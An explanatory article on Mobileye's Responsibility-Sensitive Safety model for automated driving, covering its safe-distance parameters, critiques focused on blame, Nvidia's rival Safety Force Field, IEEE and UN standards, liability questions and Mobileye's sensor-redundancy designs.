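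Koopman and colleagues' remedy is to divide the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive, into many small domains. One might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a flat, dry, divided highway. Within each domain, the car keeps the distance needed for the worst conditions in that domain, and it switches domains as conditions change. It can also switch because of a possible hazard that it hasn't detected. In near-freezing weather, it could slow down before a bridge in case there is ice, and if a ball rolled into the street, it could allow for a child following.

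The proof then applies inside each domain, but nothing proves that the car has picked the right domain. Koopman and colleagues accept this and left the mathematics of switching between domains to future work. The developer has to measure how often the car misjudges the road, so part of the statistical testing that Mobileye wanted to avoid comes back. This testing is probably easier, though, because the developer can compare the car's estimates with measured grip without waiting for a crash.

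### Vision Zero and traffic flow

In *Vision Zero* (2018), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua claimed that RSS could eliminate crashes without reducing the amount of traffic roads carry. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) describes the idea as a preventive system built on RSS.

Whether traffic would keep flowing depends on the values used in the safe-distance formula. Strauss and Mitsch proved that this distance is the minimum for the formula's assumptions, so it can be shortened only by assuming quicker reactions, stronger brakes or cars in front that brake less hard.

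Xu, Wang and Wu tested RSS against recordings of everyday driving in 2020. Hasuo quotes a set of values from their study, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. At 25 m/s, these values give a gap of about 50 metres, the same as the two-second rule for human drivers. The gap is this long despite the short response time because the formula assumes the follower brakes only gently. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour. If the formula assumed the follower braked at 6 m/s² instead, the gap would shrink to about 23 metres and the lane would carry about 3,200 cars an hour.

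Naumann and colleagues obtained a better result for Mobileye by choosing parameter values using highD, a collection of recorded traffic on German motorways. According to Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, those values allow thorough safety checks without impeding traffic. This supports the *Vision Zero* claim for motorways like those recorded, but leaves it open for icy roads and city streets.

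Lin and colleagues simulated merging, which the 2017 paper covers only in outline. They added a rule that a car joining ahead of another must leave a safe distance even if the car behind accelerates as hard as it can for the first half of the lane change. If no gap appears, the joining car must stop before its lane ends. Cars with radio links can also agree on a gap. In the simulation, their planner cut the distance needed to merge by 53% and the time by 73.5%. The simulation used an extended version of RSS and only a few cars at a time, so it provides little evidence about traffic on a whole motorway.

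They also used a reaction time of 0.83 seconds, which they report as the average in data from self-driving trials in California. With the other values that Hasuo quotes, this raises the gap at 25 m/s from 50 metres to 71 and cuts the lane's capacity from about 1,600 cars an hour to about 1,200. *Vision Zero* may well be right about traffic for a car with fast reactions and strong brakes on a dry motorway, but these figures give no reason to expect its conclusion to hold in general.

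### Avoiding fault and avoiding crashes

Many critics object to RSS for its focus on blame, which has little to do with its mathematics. When Intel announced the model in 2017, it described safe driving in terms of agreed definitions of fault. According to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Shashua later said that crashes involving self-driving cars were inevitable, that manufacturers and their suppliers would be liable, and that they needed "a model that clarifies the notion of blame".

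Soon after the 2017 paper appeared, EE Times asked Koopman and Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, what they thought of it. Both welcomed it as a first step. Koopman expected some of its assumptions to fail on real roads. Cummings said that what computer scientists call provably safe is not what test engineers would call safe. Mobileye's target for software bugs, hardware failures and sensing mistakes was one crash in a billion hours. Cummings doubted that it could make crashes from software bugs that rare, and pointed to the car industry's history of software recalls.

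Koopman has since put the objection more bluntly, writing in *The AV Blame Game* (2022) that "assigning blame does not make roads safer" and arguing that companies mostly use blame to avoid fixing safety problems. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he imagines a robotaxi that brakes so unexpectedly that human drivers keep running into it. Every crash is the other driver's fault, yet the robotaxi's passengers could be twice as likely to get hurt as people in an ordinary car.

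Koopman is criticizing crash statistics in that essay, but the example fits RSS well. Under RSS, a lead car may brake for no reason as long as it brakes no harder than *B*. Cicchino's crash study also gives some evidence of the danger, since cars with automatic braking were struck from behind more often. Koopman wants companies to report both all their crashes and the ones they caused. Comparing the two would show whether robotaxis were making roads safer or only shifting the blame to human drivers.

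Shashua (2017) answered an early version of this charge in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*. He called it a misunderstanding that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability, and wrote that human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". He cited the rules on blocked junctions and evasive manoeuvres as support. RSS does not let a car cause a second crash to avoid a worse one, because the car could be wrong about which is worse; there might, for example, be a baby in the back of the other car.

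Shashua challenged critics to find a crash in which someone is at fault under RSS but not by common sense. He said Mobileye had found none in 37 crash types that account for 99.4% of the roughly 6 million crashes in a US government study. The company later published an analysis, *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*.

This is a good answer to the charge that RSS is only about liability, because the rules require a car to make up for other people's mistakes when it can. But a model's rules could identify the driver at fault in every crash while the total number of crashes went up, so Shashua's challenge doesn't test for safety. The no-collision proof also leaves out the duty to avoid crashes that other people cause.

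In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated some of the rules into a formal logic of obligations and found a related problem. An RSS car is responsible only for crashes between itself and another road user. Suppose it brakes repeatedly, the driver behind does the same, and a third car runs into the second. The RSS car could have prevented this crash but broke no rule. In their logic, choosing not to refrain from something is the same as doing it, so they concluded that RSS permits a car to help cause crashes between other road users.

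A defender of RSS could reply that the translation turns a gap in the rules into a permission. The translation also omits the fifth rule, on avoiding crashes where possible, as too vague to formalise. The example is still hard to dismiss, because Shashua had raised a similar one himself, in which an aggressive merge makes the car behind swerve into another lane and hit someone. He wrote that a useful model has to rule out such chains of events, but RSS does so only if the other drivers also follow the rules.

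Some failures have little to do with fault or distance, so a proof about following distances hardly addresses them. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath it. They also cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. They argue that a definition of safety should cover such cases.

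### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

In March 2019, the chip company Nvidia published a rival model called Safety Force Field. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaces the list of rules with a single principle. Every road user has a "safety procedure", which for a car means braking firmly to a stop and quickly ending any sideways drift. The model calculates the car's "claimed set", which is all the space the car could occupy at each moment if it braked at least that hard.

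Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must start their safety procedures or do something that reduces the overlap at least as well. For instance, the car in front can keep driving, because braking would not help the car behind. A road user's claimed set doesn't grow during the procedure. If both cars start in time, the sets never overlap, so the cars never touch.

The guarantee is much the same as the one RSS gives a single car in ordinary traffic. The main difference is that Nvidia's model handles lengthwise and sideways movement together. Nistér and colleagues describe a car edging diagonally into a slow, crowded lane, where it is neither fully ahead of the car behind nor fully to one side of it. They argue that a model can't allow this if it always requires one of the two distances to be safe. They don't name RSS at that point, but the description matches its definition of a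 dangerous situation. Nvidia also leaves each manufacturer to add a margin for reaction time, while RSS includes response time in its formula.

Within days, Mobileye accused Nvidia of copying, matching the two models term by term and calling Safety Force Field a "close replica" of RSS. It said Nvidia had proposed working together in 2018 and then backed out. It also said Nvidia had not properly specified the safety procedure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied the next day that Shashua was "a great man, but he is wrong in this matter", as Baumer reported in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* (2019). Huang said both companies used mathematics to prevent crashes but their methods differed.

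Mobileye published first, and both models share the core idea of replacing predictions with a check that the car can make now and a response it must then carry out. But the crowded-lane example suggests that Nvidia changed more than the vocabulary. Mobileye also weakened its position by arguing that safety should not be proprietary and then pointing out that it had obtained intellectual property rights over RSS.

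### Self-driving cars and provable AI safety

RSS has also come up in a debate about whether anyone can prove an AI system safe. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes it in a three-part plan. The car's software would run on an operating-system kernel proved safe, RSS would govern the driving, and ordinary reliability engineering would quantify sensor failures. Together, these would put a known limit on the car's risk. After discussion with readers, the author added "modulo assumptions" to the essay's title.

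The author also concedes that real self-driving cars rely on neural networks, which are poorly understood and hard to prove safe in this way. Hasuo describes a partial solution. A complex controller, which could be a neural network, drives while at least one RSS condition holds. When the car is about to violate the last condition that still holds, a much simpler controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The proof then only has to cover the switch and the simple controller. This works for driving decisions but not for perception, because nothing triggers the switch if the car's cameras and software miss a pedestrian.

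## Use in standards, in law and in Mobileye's own cars

Mobileye hoped that the whole industry would adopt RSS as its definition of careful driving. An industry alliance in China adopted the main concepts of RSS. Elsewhere, standards bodies kept mainly the underlying idea that developers should state what their cars assume about other road users. No major regulator has made the RSS formula compulsory.

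### IEEE 2846

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, began work on a standard for automated driving decisions in 2019. Weast was to lead the group, which would start from RSS. According to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, the plan was for a mathematical model that could be checked by proof and adjusted to local conditions. The standard IEEE published in April 2022, IEEE 2846, is much looser. It lists the kinds of assumptions a developer's safety model has to consider and leaves the choice of model to the developer.

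Slides that IEEE (2022) prepared before publication show how this works. For a car following another, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard the car in front can brake. For a car passing a pedestrian, the developer must assume limits on how fast the pedestrian can move and accelerate sideways and how long they take to respond. The standard gives symbols for these limits but no values, and it has no pass mark. IEEE also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

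RSS is still recognisable in an optional part of the standard, which lists features that safety models tend to share, including a definition of a hazardous situation and a proper response to it.

The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence, but it leaves out the numerical values, which is an important omission. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) tries to derive them from almost three hours of drone video from a German university campus, using the most extreme value observed as each limit. In 328 cases of one car following another, no leading vehicle braked harder than about 2 m/s².

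That number is a fair description of quiet campus traffic but dangerous to use in RSS, because three hours of video without an emergency stop can't show how hard cars brake in an emergency. For example, two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the follower has a half-second response time, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s². If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 15 metres. If it can brake at only 2 m/s², the distance falls to about 1.4 metres, even with Koopman and colleagues' correction for a follower with better brakes.

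In April 2025, IEEE added IEEE 3321, a guide to choosing and checking values. In May 2026 it published an amendment, 2846a, which covers more situations and road users. The current standard is the 2022 edition plus that amendment. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting companies in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and a Waymo employee is interim chair. Neither Intel nor Mobileye has a vote, although either could be among the four non-voting companies, which the list does not name.

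### Adoption in China and by other companies

The China ITS Industry Alliance came closest to adopting RSS itself. Intel (2019) announced that the alliance had approved a proposal to base a standard on it. The resulting standard, 0116-2019, uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper response, according to Mobileye. Standards from industry alliances are voluntary in China, so this one did not require carmakers to use RSS.

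Baidu planned to put RSS into both its open-source driving software, Apollo, and a commercial version, as Intel's *Baidu to Integrate Mobileye’s Responsibility Sensitive Safety Model Into Apollo Program* announced in 2018. The open-source integration happened, but Intel's *FAQ* describes it as giving Apollo's planner additional information, which is weaker than a check that can overrule the planner. The French parts supplier Valeo agreed in January 2019 to work with Mobileye on safety standards based on RSS.

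Later in 2019, Intel and ten other companies published *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a long paper on designing and testing automated cars. The paper includes RSS in its material on planning, and Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel and Auto Industry Leaders Publish New Automated Driving Safety Framework* presented the paper as further support for RSS. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later turned the paper into a technical report, ISO/TR 4804. ISO technical reports give information but set no requirements.

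Intel also released RSS as an open-source library, ad-rss-lib, which researchers can use in the CARLA driving simulator to detect breaches or to restrict a simulated car's controls. Intel stopped maintaining the library in August 2025, according to its *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation for approving automated driving systems. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and it requires them to avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. The annex published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, contains two models of such a driver for deciding which crashes those are, and neither model is RSS.

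The first model driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice a risk and another 0.75 to start braking, then brakes hard. The second judges the gap with a formula very like the one in RSS:

*d* = *uτ* + *u*²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*) + 2 metres

Here *u* is the car's speed, *w* is the other vehicle's speed, *τ* is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, *b* is comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and *B* is the other vehicle's hardest braking, 7 m/s². Unlike RSS, the formula does not account for the car accelerating while it reacts. It also adds 2 metres so that the vehicles do not stop bumper to bumper.

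The model driver and RSS differ more in how they respond when the gap is too short. At 25 m/s the formula gives a gap of 54 metres. If the gap to a car at the same speed is 40 metres, the model driver slows gently, at about 2.3 m/s², and brakes harder only as the danger grows. A car following RSS with the same braking values would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more after its response time.

This second model comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared it with RSS and the two models then in the regulation. The centre's model was best at sorting real traffic situations into avoidable and unavoidable crashes, and the researchers put it into the proposal to amend the regulation. They criticised RSS for assuming that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully, when careful drivers slow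 down early.

That criticism is a little unfair if RSS is treated as a rule for cars, because RSS sets only the minimum response and a car may always slow down earlier. It is fairer if RSS is treated as a model of a careful human driver, which is what the regulation needed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) also treats RSS as separate from the regulation's own models. Those models have problems too. When researchers replayed 38 recorded near-crashes, one of the models generally braked later than the human drivers had.

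### Whether RSS could decide who is at fault

A court could in principle use RSS to decide who caused a crash, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) lists liability among the uses of RSS. But the answer would depend on who chose the parameters. Suppose a car follows another at 25 m/s with a gap of 35 metres, and the leader brakes at 10 m/s². The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second, then brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the leader at about 8 m/s.

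If the law sets the leader's hardest braking at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 32 metres, so the follower kept far enough back and the leader is at fault for braking too hard. If the law sets it at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 40 metres and the follower is at fault. Most regulators haven't set such numbers, but they can. IEEE's slides quote a German rule that lets an automated car assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

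A manufacturer that set its own values would be deciding in advance which of its crashes counted as its fault. This strengthens the case that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made for letting regulators choose them.

Widen and Koopman proposed a different test in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). They want the law to recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and to hold the manufacturer responsible for any breach. A court would ask whether a competent human would have avoided the harm in the same circumstances. The injured person would not have to find the faulty line of code, which in a product-liability case can require expensive experts.

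This test covers far more than following distance. A robotaxi could fail it by stopping just past a motorway ramp or by driving off with a pedestrian underneath. The test also covers perception, because a human who fails to look is negligent. If a court applied RSS using only the car's own record of what it detected, a car that failed to detect a cyclist could appear to have followed every rule, so the court would need independent evidence of where the cyclist was.

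The negligence test is less predictable, since juries apply it after the event and engineers cannot program "reasonable care" directly. RSS could still be useful as evidence, because a breach of agreed distances would count against a manufacturer, although compliance would not end the case. American courts have long treated industry practice this way. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios even though few other owners carried them.

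### The red light in Jerusalem

In May 2018, one of Mobileye's test cars drove through a red light in Jerusalem with a television crew aboard. Shashua explained that the car's camera had correctly identified the red light. The light also had a transponder that transmitted its colour to the car by radio, and the crew's wireless cameras had interfered with the signal. The car followed the radio signal instead of its camera. Mobileye said better shielding would prevent a repeat.

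The explanation is plausible, and ordinary traffic lights don't have these transponders. But shielding fixes only the interference. The car had correct information from one source and relied on the other. RSS could not correct that error, because its rules start from the car's perception of the road.

### True Redundancy

Mobileye classes its systems as "eyes-on" if the driver must keep watching the road, "eyes-off" if the driver may look away, and "driver-out" if the car needs no driver. When nobody is watching the road, the car has to catch its own sensing mistakes. A Mobileye design called True Redundancy is meant to do this with two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, that each build a complete picture of the surroundings. Many other developers combine all the sensor data into a single picture from the start.

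The main advantage is that Mobileye can test the subsystems separately. If each one misses something important once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testing each subsystem takes tens of thousands of hours, while testing the pair directly would take hundreds of millions. By the same reasoning, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could support a target of one fatal error in a billion hours.

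If 1% of the failures have a shared cause, such as heavy spray or an object that neither subsystem has learned to recognise, the two subsystems fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as if all their failures were independent. Better sensors also help less, because making each subsystem ten times more reliable would make independent failures coincide 100 times less often but make shared failures only ten times rarer.

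Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allowed joint failures to be more common than independence would predict, but only up to a constant factor, which is 100 in the example above. They expected this factor to be modest because sensors fail in different ways. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, and metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expected cameras to miss real objects and lidar to report objects that aren't there.

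These are good physical reasons to expect less overlap, but Mobileye does not appear to have published a count of how often its two subsystems fail together. In the best-known experiment on independence, in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than independence would predict. Mobileye's subsystems use different sensors, so their failures should overlap less than those programs' failures did, but their developers can still overlook the same rare situation.

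Mobileye could measure the overlap between the subsystems' failures, but this could take a lot of driving. To show with the usual 95% confidence that no more than 1% of one subsystem's failures are shared, it would need to observe about 300 failures, none of them shared. That would take 3 million hours, or less than a year for 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day. The figure of one in 100 million roughly requires that no more than 0.01% are shared, and showing that would take 300 million hours. Testing the subsystems separately therefore saves most of the driving only if Mobileye can justify independence in some other way.

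### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Two subsystems also can't deal with every kind of mistake. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it will rarely miss a real obstacle, but it will brake for false alarms from either. If it brakes only when both agree, it will brake for fewer false alarms but miss more real obstacles. A third subsystem allows a majority vote on yes-or-no questions. Voting works less well for the shape of a lane, since three subsystems might produce three slightly different curves.

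Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design extends the majority vote to such cases:

1. The Primary proposes an answer, such as the path of the lane.
2. The Guardian checks whether that answer is acceptable, without having to produce one of its own.
3. If the Guardian accepts it, the car uses it.
4. If the Guardian rejects it, the car uses the answer from the Fallback, a separate subsystem.

The car goes wrong only when two of the Primary, Guardian and Fallback are wrong together. If only the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its answer and the Fallback supplies a good one. If only the Guardian is wrong and it rejects a good answer, the Fallback still supplies a good one. If each is wrong once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two are wrong together about three times in 100 million hours, the same rate as with a majority vote. Mistakes that they have in common weaken this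 design, as they do True Redundancy.

Eberhart and colleagues proved the safety of a similar arrangement for driving decisions. They studied a car pulling over to a chosen stopping place. The car's first backup controller reaches that place safely as long as other cars hold their speed. If they don't, a second backup controller drops the goal of reaching that place and follows the basic RSS rule to avoid a collision. Proofs like this do not extend to perception, so Mobileye has to test its Guardian statistically.

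### Compound AI and end-to-end driving

Mobileye calls this kind of system, with several learned and hand-designed parts, "compound AI". In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argued for it over end-to-end learned driving. One of their arguments is that a network trained to copy human drivers learns what is common, but some common behaviour is wrong, such as rolling through a stop sign, and some correct behaviour is rare. Developers therefore have to filter the training data, and they need hand-written rules to choose the examples, although they had hoped to avoid such rules.

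They also compare a driving system that uses known geometry and physics to a language model that calls a calculator instead of learning long multiplication from examples. Building in this structure adds some statistical bias, because the structure may be slightly wrong, but reduces the errors that come from limited data. They add that a single network trained on several sensors may come to rely on whichever is easiest to learn from, which would leave little real redundancy.

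Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, defended the end-to-end approach in October 2025. One of his examples is a car that could avoid a large puddle by briefly using the oncoming lane. It's hard to write a rule that weighs a splash against the risk of oncoming traffic, but human drivers make such choices constantly, and a network can learn from them. He also argued that separating perception from planning loses information. A list of objects might include birds near the road but not whether they look about to cross.

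The argument that networks copy bad habits is weaker than it was, because developers can also train them by trial and error in simulation and penalise bad driving. The redundancy argument is stronger, but it doesn't require Mobileye's full design. In January 2026 Nvidia presented a system for Mercedes-Benz that runs a conventional safety system alongside an end-to-end network. RSS could serve as the safety system for any developer's network.

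Results on the road don't support Mobileye's position yet. Tesla began some robotaxi rides in Austin without an employee in the car in January 2026, while Mobileye's public rides still have safety drivers. Wayve won the Volkswagen contract partly on technology. Neither fact shows that end-to-end driving is safer, since a company can remove the driver too early and a carmaker can choose badly. Waymo has by far the strongest published injury record, and its system combines the two approaches. Waymo trains a large model end to end but keeps structured descriptions of the road inside it, and a separate layer in the car checks the model's proposed path.
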